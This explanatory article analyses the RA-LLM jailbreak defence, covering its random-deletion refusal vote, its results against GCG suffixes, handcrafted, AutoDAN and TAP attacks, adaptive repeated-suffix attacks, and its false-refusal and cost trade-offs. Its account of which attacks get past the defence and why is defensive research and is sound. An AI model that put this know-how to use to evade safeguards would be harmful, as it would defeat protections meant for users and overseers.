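# Bochuan Cao's RA-LLM experiments against GCG suffixes and handcrafted jailbreaks

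## What did the experiments test, and how were they set up?

Robustly Aligned LLM (RA-LLM) is a defence for chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs). It aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written or computed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Bochuan Cao, Yuanpu Cao, Lu Lin and Jinghui Chen of Pennsylvania State University proposed it in September 2023, and the final paper appeared at a conference in August 2024. RA-LLM leaves the underlying model unchanged. It makes several copies of an incoming prompt, deletes random parts of each, and blocks the prompt if the model refuses too many of the copies.

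Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* that this check cuts the attack success rate "from nearly 100% to around 10% or less". How strong that claim is depends on which attacks they ran, which models they tested, and what they counted as a success.

### The weakness and the attacks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, often by having people or other models rate sample answers and then training towards the better-rated ones. The trained models mostly refuse harmful requests that are made plainly, but an attacker can get them to answer by adding other text to the same request. Most attacks put this text at the end, though Cao and colleagues also allow for it at the start or in the middle.

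Cao and colleagues test RA-LLM mainly against GCG suffixes and handcrafted jailbreak prompts. People write the handcrafted prompts in ordinary language, typically as an elaborate role-play or an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase. Cao and colleagues consider these prompts the more widespread threat because they need no computing power.

The other type is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Earlier jailbreaks took a lot of human ingenuity and broke easily. GCG instead searches automatically for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when added after a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It guides the search with gradients, numbers from inside the model that indicate how a change in the input would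 shift the output. The resulting string, called an adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish.

Cao and colleagues ran two kinds of GCG attack, both with GCG's default settings. What they call an individual attack fits a suffix to one request and one model, while a transfer attack uses a suffix meant to work across many requests and several models, so the attacker can reuse it.

### How RA-LLM reaches a decision

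One alternative is to have another model judge whether each answer is harmful. Cao and colleagues object that such judges tend to flag innocent text that contains alarming words, such as a news report or a safety warning, and that the basis for their verdicts is unclear. They add that "harmful" does not cover everything a developer might want a model to refuse, such as a breach of privacy. RA-LLM therefore uses the refusals the model has already learned, so it can protect only where the model would refuse the plain request.

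The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the full prompt. If the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, RA-LLM rejects the prompt at once.
2. Otherwise RA-LLM makes *n* copies of the prompt and deletes a share *p* of the tokens from each, choosing them at random. The defaults are 20 copies and 30% of the tokens.
3. The model starts a reply to every copy. About 10 tokens are enough, because refusals tend to open in the same few ways ("I'm sorry", "I can not"), and RA-LLM checks each opening against a list of such phrases.
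4. If the share of refusals exceeds a threshold *t*, by default 0.2, RA-LLM blocks the prompt. If not, the user receives the model's original answer to the full prompt.

Suppose a user asks, "What is the best way to keep fresh basil green?" Counting each word as one token and ignoring the question mark, the question has ten tokens, and RA-LLM deletes three from each copy. One copy might read "What is best to keep basil green", which the model can easily answer. Another might read "What is the way to fresh green", and the model may well apologise and say that it does not understand. If two of the 20 replies begin with an apology, the share is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the user gets the answer to the original question. The threshold is above zero because otherwise one apology caused by a garbled copy would block a harmless question.

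The deletions should have the opposite effect on an attack prompt. GCG tunes its suffix token by token, so losing a few tokens tends to break it, while the harmful request usually stays clear enough for the model to recognise and refuse. A single trial would be unreliable, because Cao and colleagues print examples of attack prompts where the model refused one shortened copy and complied with another. It is less obvious why deletion should work on a handcrafted prompt, because a role-play of several hundred words repeats its instructions many times and much of the sense survives when 30% of the words are gone.

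RA-LLM can only estimate how often the model would refuse shortened versions of a prompt. A 20-token prompt with six tokens deleted has 38,760 possible versions, and the defence samples 20 of them, so the verdict on a borderline prompt depends partly on chance. If the model refuses 30% of an attack's shortened copies, which is above the threshold, the attack will still get through on roughly one attempt in four.

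That figure assumes the rule as the algorithm states it, where RA-LLM blocks a prompt only if the share of refusals is greater than 0.2, which means five or more out of 20. In an appendix on running time, however, Cao and colleagues treat four refusals as enough, which would let the same borderline attack through about one time in nine. The appendix also says that RA-LLM stops sampling as soon as the remaining trials cannot change the verdict. For example, it can stop after six trials if four were refusals, or after 17 if none were.

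Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Take a harmful request of *N* tokens and an attack text of *M* tokens, inserted at any point. Now replace the attack text with *M* meaningless filler tokens, delete at random as before, and measure how often the model refuses. Let *c* be the probability that at least one token of the attack text survives a deletion. The theorem has two conditions:

- The refusal rate with filler must exceed *t* + *c*, wherever the filler stands.
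- The request must be long enough for a deletion to be able to remove the whole attack text, which works out as *N* ≥ *M*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If both conditions hold, RA-LLM will block the attack, given enough trials. The proof works because the attacked prompt and the filler version are identical once every attack token is removed, so the attack can lower the refusal rate by at most *c*.

At the default settings, this guarantee covers almost no attacks. A refusal rate cannot be higher than 1, so with *t* at 0.2 the theorem requires *c* to be below 0.8. A one-token attack text survives deletion 70% of the time, which can just meet the condition. With two tokens, at least one survives more than 90% of the time, so the condition cannot be met. The suffixes that Cao and colleagues print are many tokens long, so the case for RA-LLM has to come from the experiments.

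### Models, prompts and scores

Most of the tests used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the handcrafted prompts, Cao and colleagues added GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, a closed model available through OpenAI's paid interface. GCG needs a model's gradients, which OpenAI did not release. A suffix built on another model could have been tried on GPT-3.5 without them, but the main GCG results cover only the two open models.

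The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats and discriminatory remarks, and 500 "harmful behaviours", which are requests that a model should refuse. Cao and colleagues tested the attacks on a sample of 150 behaviours.

For the handcrafted attacks, Cao and colleagues used the five jailbreaks with the most votes on 12 September 2023 on jailbreakchat.com, where users shared jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. They combined each jailbreak with 30 randomly chosen AdvBench requests, again making 150 prompts. To check whether RA-LLM also rejected ordinary users' requests, they drew 150 harmless questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing queries.

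With 150 prompts per test, each prompt accounts for two thirds of a percentage point, and a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about five points. The true uncertainty is probably larger for the handcrafted attacks, because their 150 prompts are variations on five texts, each paired with 30 requests. If RA-LLM works well against one of those texts, it is likely to work for most of the requests paired with it.

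Two scores summarise the results:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attack prompts that get past the model's safety training. Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model gives a meaningful response and does not decline with typical refusal text.
- **Benign answering rate (BAR)** is the share of harmless questions that the model does not refuse.

Cao and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the benign answering rate (BAR) with and without RA-LLM. A good defence lowers the ASR and barely changes the BAR. Both scores are needed because a chatbot that refused every prompt would have a perfect ASR of zero but would also refuse benign requests.

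The way the GCG suffixes were made affects how to read the results. In the main tests, the search optimized them against the model without RA-LLM and did not account for random deletion. An attacker who knew about the defence might have searched for suffixes that still worked after parts of the prompt were deleted.

The experiments counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse, without judging whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm. This can make the ASR too high or too low. A rambling, useless reply counts as a success if it contains no apology, while a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" and then complies can count as a refusal. RA-LLM's own check has the same limitation because it examines only the first few words of each reply. Other researchers have scored jailbreaks by the content of the answer, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

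### The three versions of the paper

The September 2023 version described the method and the tests against GCG and handcrafted prompts. By December 2023, the appendices also compared the method with two competing defences. In one, a model classifies its own answer as harmful or harmless. The other flags prompts with high perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. The same revision reported running times on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

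In the June 2024 version, Cao and his colleagues moved their estimate of computing costs to an appendix and added two newer automated attacks to the survey of earlier work. AutoDAN starts from a handcrafted jailbreak and evolves variants of it with a genetic algorithm, and TAP refines candidate prompts over repeated rounds. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2024) published the final paper under the same title in the proceedings of the 62nd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in Bangkok from 11 to 16 August 2024.

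## How far did attack success rates fall?

In the main tests of the final paper, RA-LLM cut the attack success rate from 78.7–98.7% to 6.7–12.0%. The table gives the percentages Cao and colleagues report, with the number of successful attacks out of 150 in brackets. The last column adds a 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Attack | Model | ASR, undefended | ASR with RA-LLM | 95% interval with RA-LLM |
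|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, individual | Vicuna-7B | 98.7% (148) | 10.7% (16) | 7–17% |
| GCG, individual | Guanaco-7B | 96.0% (144) | 6.7% (10) | 4–12% |
| GCG, transfer | Vicuna-7B | 83.3% (125) | 11.3% (17) | 7–17% |
| GCG, transfer | Guanaco-7B | 78.7% (118) | 8.7% (13) | 5–14% |
| Handcrafted | Vicuna-7B | 98.7% (148) | 12.0% (18) | 8–18% |
| Handcrafted | Guanaco-7B | 94.7% (142) | 9.3% (14) | 6–15% |
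| Handcrafted | GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 82.0% (123) | 8.0% (12) | 5–13% |

The drop in every row is far too large to be due to chance. The differences between the defended rates could be due to chance, because all seven intervals overlap. Guanaco's rate is lower than Vicuna's against each type of attack, but even the combined totals (37 successes for Guanaco and 51 for Vicuna, out of 450 attacks each) could differ that much by chance.

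Cao and colleagues first ran GCG and kept 150 requests on which it had worked, so the undefended success rates for individual GCG attacks were bound to be high. This selection probably made little difference on Vicuna. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, individual suffixes succeeded on 99% of the requests tried against that model, without requests being selected this way.

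The first preprint used 100 prompts per test and got almost the same results as the later, larger samples, which reduced the uncertainty. In the preprint, the success rate of individual GCG attacks fell from 100% to 11%, and that of handcrafted prompts fell from 100% to 12% in one test and from 97% to 7% in another.

Cao and colleagues describe the handcrafted results as "even better" than the GCG ones, which their own figures do not support. On both open models, slightly more handcrafted prompts than GCG prompts got past the defence: 18 against 16 or 17 on Vicuna, and 14 against 10 or 13 on Guanaco. GPT-3.5 had the lowest handcrafted rate of the three models, but it had no GCG test to compare with. The gaps are small enough that the fair reading is "about equally good". (The text also gives Vicuna's undefended handcrafted rate as 98.4%, where the table has 98.7%. No whole number of successes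 out of 150 comes to 98.4%.)

GPT-3.5's 8.0% attack success rate with RA-LLM is low partly because the model refused 27 of the 150 handcrafted prompts even without RA-LLM. RA-LLM stopped about 90% of the prompts that did work, the same share as on Guanaco and close to the 88% on Vicuna. On this evidence, RA-LLM was no more effective on the larger commercial model than on the small open ones.

### Why deletion works on GCG suffixes

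Random deletion could stop a GCG attack by removing the whole suffix, which leaves a plain harmful request that the model refuses, or by damaging the suffix enough that it no longer works. The theorem relies on complete removal, but that cannot explain the results.

The theorem requires the request to have *N* ≥ *M*(1 − *p*)/*p* tokens, where *M* is the length of the suffix and *p* is the fraction of tokens deleted. GCG's default suffix is 20 tokens long, so with 30% of the tokens deleted, the request must have at least 47 tokens (20 × 0.7/0.3 = 46.7). In their cost estimate, Cao and colleagues put the average input at 22.58 tokens, less than half that length.

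If a 22-token request is followed by a 20-token suffix, RA-LLM keeps about 29 of the 42 tokens in each copy and deletes 13. Even if all 13 deletions fell on the suffix, seven of its tokens would remain, so the model never receives the request by itself, however many copies RA-LLM makes. In a typical copy, the suffix loses about six tokens and keeps 14.

A longer request would hardly help. Deleting the entire suffix becomes possible once the request reaches 47 tokens, but the 20 deletions would have to hit exactly the 20 suffix tokens, a chance of about one in 58 quadrillion. As the request gets longer, the chance rises towards 0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion. At least one suffix token therefore survives in practically every copy.

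The measured success on short requests must come from damage to the suffix. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a related defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies. Before building it, Robey and colleagues altered some of the characters in GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna and Llama 2, then tried them again. Changing 10% of the characters cut the success rate below 1% for at least one kind of change, though the paper's text and figure caption differ on which kind. This supports the expectation that a suffix tuned token by token breaks easily.

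RA-LLM needs only five refusals out of 20 to block an attack, so deletions that break the attack in only some of the copies can still greatly reduce the ASR. If every copy of every attack had the same 36% chance of being refused, only about one attack in ten would get through, which is close to what Cao and colleagues measured.

Some GCG attacks still succeeded, probably because some suffixes are harder to disrupt than others. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which revisits the mathematics behind SmoothLLM, treats suffixes as generally but not perfectly fragile. SmoothLLM's original guarantee relied on the stricter assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed.

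Deletion also damages the request, which loses about seven of its 22 tokens in a typical copy of the 42-token example. If the word that makes the request harmful is among them, the model may have no reason to refuse, and that copy counts in the attacker's favour. The fragility test in *SmoothLLM* could not detect this because it altered only the suffix.

RA-LLM's perfect result in another GCG test is harder to interpret. In the "harmful strings" version of the attack, the attacker tries to make the model output one exact sentence, and the prompt consists only of the 20 computed tokens. RA-LLM cut the ASR on Vicuna from 84% to 0%, though with 100 prompts the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this setting does not really fit their assumptions, since the prompt contains no separate request for the model to recognise and refuse. The model probably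 apologised for not understanding the damaged gibberish, and RA-LLM counted the apology as a refusal. If so, the test shows little about whether deletion helps a model recognise harmful requests.

Handcrafted prompts are longer than GCG suffixes, so more of their text remains after RA-LLM deletes tokens. If a 300-token role-play surrounds a 22-token request, RA-LLM deletes about 97 tokens and leaves at least 203 tokens of the role-play. Yet RA-LLM blocked these prompts about as often as GCG suffixes. The deletions presumably weaken the instructions enough that the model's training leads it to refuse some copies, and refusals in a quarter of the copies are enough to block the prompt. In one example from the paper, the model drops the assigned character after deletion and describes itself as a language model that cannot always help. Cao and colleagues did not measure which missing words cause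 this, so the explanation is less certain than the one for GCG.

Weak guarantees like RA-LLM's are common among defences that randomly alter the prompt. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculated how many changed tokens a defence could provably withstand if it randomly masked or replaced parts of a prompt before a model judged whether the prompt was safe. With random replacement, the guarantee for a detector built on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a detector built on Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix. Both figures are well below the 20 tokens that GCG changes. The calculations apply to safety detectors rather than to RA-LLM's count of refusals, but they suggest that a better proof alone would not extend RA-LLM's guarantee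 to ordinary GCG attacks.

### Two attacks that did better

The claim that RA-LLM reduces attack success rates to "around 10% or less" dates from September 2023. Cao and colleagues later added two automated attacks to the final paper, both of which produce readable text.

Liu, Xu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) uses a language model to vary a handcrafted jailbreak and then recombine the most effective variants. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) presents TAP, a method in which one language model rewrites a request and another picks the versions most likely to succeed.

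On Vicuna, RA-LLM cut AutoDAN's success rate from 90.7% to 42.0% (136 successes to 63), stopping only a little over half of the attacks that had worked. The 95% interval for the defended rate is 34% to 50%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between this result and the claim. TAP's success rate fell from 98.0% to 16.0% (147 successes to 24), with an interval of 11% to 23%, which is a large reduction but still above the claimed level.

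AutoDAN's result is surprising because its prompts descend from the same kind of role-play that RA-LLM handled well, but tuning may explain the difference. People write handcrafted jailbreaks by trial and error and share them for use on many models. Liu and colleagues score each AutoDAN variant by how likely the target model is to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, and keep the highest scorers. A prompt that makes agreement very likely may still work after losing 30% of its tokens. AutoDAN prompts also spread their instructions over whole sentences and paragraphs, so no single token matters as much as in a GCG suffix.

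TAP poses a different problem because it can reword the request itself. RA-LLM can protect only where the model would refuse the request on its own, and after several rounds of rewording, the model may no longer refuse it. The rewording also makes the successes harder to interpret. *Tree of Attacks* counts a success only if the model gives the information the attacker wanted, whereas Cao and colleagues generally count any meaningful answer that is not a refusal. Under the looser rule, some of the 24 successes could be harmless answers to a request that TAP had softened.

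RA-LLM's main tests support the headline attack success rate of about 10% for GCG suffixes and five popular jailbreaks from 2023, but not for readable prompts that an algorithm has tuned to the model.

### Comparison with other defences

Cao and colleagues compared RA-LLM with two other kinds of defence on the open models. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for Vicuna first and Guanaco second. The GCG column covers individual attacks.

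| Defence | ASR, GCG | ASR, handcrafted | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% / 96.0% | 98.7% / 94.7% | 99.3% / 95.3% |
| RA-LLM | 10.7% / 6.7% | 12.0% / 9.3% | 98.7% / 92.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 98.0% / 100% |
| Self-checking, same model | 22.7% / 52.0% | not reported | 68.7% / 41.3% |
| Checking by GPT-3.5 | 8.0% / 8.7% | not reported | 90.0% / 87.3% |

If a language model gives each token a probability of one in 50, given the words before it, the text has a perplexity of 50. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter rejects prompts above a cut-off. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed the filter as a simple defense against GCG, and Cao and colleagues used it with a cut-off from later work.

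The perplexity filter did better than RA-LLM against GCG. On Vicuna, no attacks succeeded against the filter, while 16 succeeded against RA-LLM. On Guanaco, six succeeded against the filter and 10 against RA-LLM, a difference that could be chance. However, the filter passed every handcrafted prompt, because people had written them in normal sentences, which gave them low perplexity.

The filter's percentages seem to count only whether the filter let a prompt through, not whether the model then answered it. If they included the model's own refusals, the attack success rate (ASR) for handcrafted jailbreaks could hardly be 100% on models that refused a few of those prompts without any defence, and the benign answering rate (BAR) on Guanaco could hardly exceed the undefended 95.3%. Counting those refusals would lower the filter's handcrafted ASR to about 98.7% and 94.7%, and its BAR on Guanaco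 to about 95.3%. This doesn't affect the main finding, but it reduces the filter's apparent lead over RA-LLM in Guanaco's BAR from eight points to about three.

Other researchers have found the same difference between gibberish and readable attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter against instructions an attacker had hidden in material the model retrieves, such as an email. The filter worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly on one that produces readable text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that inspect or alter prompts, likewise concludes that perplexity is informative only when attacks have unusually high perplexity.

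Cao and colleagues took their cut-off from a paper on a different attack also called AutoDAN. That other *AutoDAN* (2023) uses gradients to build readable suffixes. These had a perplexity of 12, against a median of 126 for normal users' prompts, so they were more predictable than a typical prompt. A filter would have had to reject over 90% of harmless prompts to push that attack's success rate below 60%.

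The filter's high BAR may also be partly due to the test questions, which were plain search queries. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* found that its filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts from a more general collection. According to Google's report, code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a filter on a chatbot that handles such material could raise more false alarms than Cao and colleagues saw.

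The other rival defense was LLM Self Defense, which Alec Helbling and colleagues proposed in August 2023. It has a model judge each answer, either the one that wrote it or another. Vicuna and Guanaco judged their own answers poorly. Vicuna let through 22.7% of GCG attacks and rejected 47 of the 150 harmless questions, while Guanaco let through 52.0% and rejected 88. Cao and colleagues report that the small models often gave neither of the permitted verdicts, sometimes continuing the text they were supposed to judge and sometimes not responding at all.

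GPT-3.5 was a much better judge and stopped GCG attacks about as well as RA-LLM did, but using it led to more refusals of harmless questions, which Cao and colleagues attribute to overcaution. The difference is clear on Vicuna, with 15 refusals when GPT-3.5 was the judge and two with RA-LLM. On Guanaco the counts were 19 and 12, which is weak evidence with samples of this size. Using GPT-3.5 as a judge also requires a second, stronger model, whereas RA-LLM uses only the model it protects.

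RA-LLM was worse than a perplexity filter at stopping GCG and no better than GPT-3.5, but it was the only defence in the comparison that Cao and colleagues showed working on both GCG and handcrafted prompts while still answering at least 92% of harmless questions. A developer could run a perplexity filter first and RA-LLM second, which should catch nearly all the GCG suffixes and most of the handcrafted prompts. Attacks like Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN would still be a problem, because they are fluent enough to pass the filter and, on Vicuna, they got past RA-LLM 42% of the time.

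## How many harmless questions were refused, and how do the settings change the balance?

RA-LLM caused few extra refusals of harmless questions. Cao and colleagues report these results for the 150 Bing queries:

| Model | BAR, undefended | BAR with RA-LLM | Questions refused, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1, rising to 2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 95.3% | 92.0% | 7, rising to 12 |
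| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 1 in both cases |

RA-LLM can only add to a model's own refusals, so seven of Guanaco's 12 were its own and RA-LLM added the other five. That is 3.5% of the 143 questions Guanaco would otherwise have answered, but the sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. The single extra refusal on Vicuna is compatible with a rate of up to about 4%. The first preprint gave one pair of figures, 100% and 99%, for both open models, so the higher rate of added refusals on Guanaco appeared only with the larger sample.

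### Why deletion causes false refusals

Deletion can garble a harmless prompt so much that the model apologises for not understanding it, and RA-LLM counts the apology as a refusal. For example, Cao and colleagues note that "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?"

The models must have answered the great majority of shortened copies of harmless questions in the tests. If every copy of every question had the same chance of drawing a refusal, a chance of about 6% would account for the extra refusal on Vicuna, and one of just under 10% for the five on Guanaco. Real questions vary, and probably most drew no refusals while a few drew many. One might expect fewer answers, since a ten-token question that depends on two particular words keeps both in only 47% of copies. The models presumably inferred what was missing or answered a vaguer question.

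Search queries are also an easy test. They tend to be short and plain, and most concern subjects that no chat model would refuse to discuss, so RA-LLM would wrongly refuse them almost only when the deleted words leave the model confused. A harmless question that sounds more like a forbidden one carries a second risk, because deletion can remove the words that show it is harmless. For example, "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn?" is no longer recognizable as a gardening question without "weeds" and "lawn".

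XSTest includes safe questions worded to sound dangerous, to test whether a model wrongly refuses them. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a defence labelled "Robust Aligned" refused every safe XSTest question on both models they tried. This defence is probably RA-LLM, because the toolkit described in *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) includes a defence with the same name, and the paper discusses RA-LLM among methods of that type.

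### The dropping ratio and the threshold

Cao and colleagues varied RA-LLM's three settings one at a time, using GCG attacks on Vicuna. They found that a larger dropping ratio (*p*) blocks more attacks but can significantly lower the BAR, which stays high at smaller ratios.

Both effects follow from how much text is left. At *p* = 0.1, a typical copy keeps 18 tokens of a 20-token suffix, which may be enough for the attack to work. At 0.5, it keeps about 10. Raising *p* also removes necessary words from harmless questions more often. The ten-token question that depends on two words keeps both in 80% of copies at *p* = 0.1 but in only 22% at 0.5.

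A very high drop ratio *p* would probably block attacks by removing most of the prompt. The model would often reply that it didn't understand, whether the prompt had been an attack or a request for a recipe. A low attack success rate at a high *p* is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything harmful.

With 20 trials, the share of refusals changes in steps of 0.05, so the threshold (*t*) effectively sets how many trials must end in refusal before a question is rejected, which is five at the default. Cao and colleagues report that too low a threshold leads to more refusals of harmless questions, and that a very high one reduces successful attacks only to a limited extent.

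The paper gives exact figures for one alternative setting. Raising *t* to 0.35, so that blocking a prompt takes eight refusals, returned Vicuna's BAR to its undefended level but raised the ASR from 10.7% to 15.3%. Compared with the default setting, RA-LLM refused one fewer of the 150 harmless questions and let through seven more of the 150 attacks.

The higher threshold may still be worthwhile, because most chatbots receive far more harmless prompts than attacks. If a chatbot received a million prompts, one in a thousand of them an attack, and Vicuna's measured differences held exactly, the higher threshold would let about 47 more attacks through and avoid refusing roughly 6,700 harmless prompts. The second number rests on a single question in the test, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, a developer can't choose a threshold from the two scores alone and also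 needs to know roughly how common attacks are.

The modest rise in ASR also shows that the attacks differed widely. If every copy had a 36% chance of refusal, the result at the default threshold would fit, but 56% of attacks would get through at *t* = 0.35, where the measured figure was 15.3%. Vicuna must have refused well over a third of the copies for most attacks and very few copies for a minority. Adjusting the threshold stops few of the attacks in that minority unless the developer sets it very low.

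*EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which concerns methods for tracing the result of such votes back to individual words, uses a lower threshold of 0.1 and describes the threshold as a control on mistaken rejections. With 20 trials, three refusals would then be enough to block a prompt. If each copy of a harmless question had a 10% chance of drawing a refusal, the question would be blocked about 32% of the time, compared with 4% at the default threshold.

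### What more trials buy

Raising the number of trials (*n*) makes the verdict on a borderline prompt depend less on chance. Let *q* be the chance that the model refuses one randomly shortened copy of a given prompt. The number of refusals in *n* independent trials then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of a block is the chance of reaching the required number:

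P(block) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = the required number up to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials end in refusal. The table shows the formula's results for the default 20 trials and for 10 trials, where the default threshold requires three refusals. It also includes the four-refusal rule from the appendix on running time.

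| Chance of refusal per copy (*q*) | 20 trials, 5 refusals needed | 20 trials, 4 refusals needed | 10 trials, 3 refusals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 76.2% | 89.3% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 94.5% |

A perfect vote would block every prompt with *q* above the threshold and none below it. Twenty trials come closer to this than ten. For a prompt with *q* at 10%, probably a harmless one that the model sometimes misinterprets, going from ten trials to 20 cuts the chance of a false refusal from 7.0% to 4.3%. For an attack with *q* at 30%, it raises the chance of a block from about 62% to 76%. This second gain is partly due to rounding, because the smallest share of refusals that leads to a block is 0.3 with ten trials (three refusals) but 0.25 with 20 (five refusals).

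These differences matter only for borderline prompts, which helps explain why the BAR stayed close to 100% and the ASR stayed relatively low when Cao and colleagues reduced the number of trials to 15 or even 10. If the model refuses hardly any copies of most harmless questions and at least half the copies of most attacks, ten trials will usually separate the two. A developer could therefore halve the computation needed for the check with a small loss of accuracy, at least against GCG on Vicuna. The loss would be greater for attacks that the model refuses in only a quarter or a third of copies.

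Whether the defence rejects a prompt at four refusals or five affects harmless prompts more than whether it runs ten trials or 20. At *q* = 10%, the appendix's four-refusal rule triples the chance of a false refusal, from 4.3% to 13.3%, while at *q* = 50% it barely changes the chance of stopping an attack. If the main tests used that rule, the published scores come from a stricter defence than the algorithm describes, and implementing the algorithm as written would probably produce slightly fewer false refusals and slightly more successful attacks.

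### The cost in time

Cao and colleagues timed RA-LLM on 150 attack prompts and let the undefended model write up to 1,000 tokens per answer. All times are averages per prompt.

| Model | Normal answer | Extra time with early stopping | Extra time with all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 20.97 s | 3.93 s (19%) | 9.26 s (44%) |
| Guanaco-7B | 30.36 s | 3.76 s (12%) | 12.84 s (42%) |

On Vicuna, a perplexity filter added 1.45 seconds, while having the model judge its own answer added 49.0 seconds, more than twice the time it took to write the answer. RA-LLM takes much less computation than self-checking because each trial needs only about ten tokens of output.

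The figures with early stopping understate the time needed in ordinary use, because early stopping saves the most time on attack prompts. Judging by the times, RA-LLM averaged eight or nine trials on Vicuna and about six on Guanaco, which is consistent with the models refusing at least half the copies of most attacks.

RA-LLM can't stop as early on a harmless prompt, because it needs at least 17 trials to clear it, or 16 under the five-refusal rule. Seventeen trials would take about 7.9 seconds on Vicuna and 10.9 on Guanaco. Nearly all prompts are harmless on most services, so the typical chatbot user would face a delay near the upper figures in the table, and developers should plan for those figures.

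The percentage increases would also be larger for shorter answers, because the trials take about the same time whatever the length of the final answer. A question that Vicuna could answer in five seconds would take more than twice as long with RA-LLM. Mia and colleagues measured a large relative increase with the defence they call "Robust Aligned". On Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent open model, the average time for the final response rose from 4.28 to 21.46 seconds. Their system and prompts differ from those of Cao and colleagues, so the times in seconds are not comparable, but their responses without the defence were much quicker and the relative increase was correspondingly greater.

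Running the trials in parallel would shorten the wait, since no trial depends on the result of another. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that two similar defences added less delay when they ran their checks in batches instead of one after another. The delay fell from 4.2 to 0.88 seconds for erase-and-check, which examines versions of a prompt with some tokens removed, and from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds for SmoothLLM. Running all 20 of RA-LLM's trials in one batch would rule out early stopping, but early stopping saves little on harmless prompts.

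### The cost in tokens

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge for each token it reads or writes. Cao and colleagues estimated the cost of RA-LLM from OpenAI's 2023 prices, which for GPT-4 were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens.

In the paper's data, the average prompt had 22.58 tokens and the average answer 275.25, which together cost about 1.7 cents. RA-LLM then sends 20 copies of the prompt, each with 70% of its tokens, and receives up to ten tokens for each copy. This adds about 2.1 cents, or 1.25 times the cost of the ordinary answer. At GPT-3.5's prices, the extra was about 1.5 times the ordinary cost. The estimate assumes that all 20 trials run, which is nearly right for harmless prompts.

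The share is higher than in the timing tests partly because a model reads the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. Reading 20 shortened prompts therefore adds little to the wait, but the customer still pays for every token.

Long prompts are much more expensive to check because RA-LLM processes 20 copies at 70% of the original length, which adds 14 input tokens for each token in the prompt. If a user pasted in a 2,000-token document and received an answer of the same average length, the ordinary cost at GPT-4's 2023 prices would be about 7.7 cents and the check would add 85 cents, or 11 times as much. Cao and colleagues based their estimate on prompts of about 23 tokens, so it fits a chatbot that answers short questions but not one that summarises reports or reviews code.

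Cao and colleagues suggest a change that could reduce both false refusals and costs. A developer could train the model to begin every safety refusal with a special token that it never uses when it is merely confused. Confused replies to garbled harmless questions would then no longer count towards a block. RA-LLM would also need to generate and check only one token per trial, which at GPT-4's prices would cut the extra cost for their average prompt from 1.25 to about 0.6 times the ordinary cost. They left this for future work. The change would require retraining the model, which RA-LLM currently avoids, and it might let through attacks that RA-LLM now stops only because the damaged text confuses the model.

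## Did the results hold against adaptive attacks and in other researchers' tests?

The main tests used attacks that took no account of RA-LLM, so the final paper adds three tests of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence. Two other research groups have since tested RA-LLM against a wider range of attacks, and one also measured how often it refuses safe questions.

### Attackers who know about the defence

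In the first test, Cao and colleagues repeated the adversarial text within the prompt, which makes random deletion less likely to remove all of it. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the attacks that worked on the undefended model also got past RA-LLM.

| Repetitions | ASR, undefended | ASR with RA-LLM | Share getting past RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11% | 11% |
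| 2 | 46% | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 31% | 3% | 10% |

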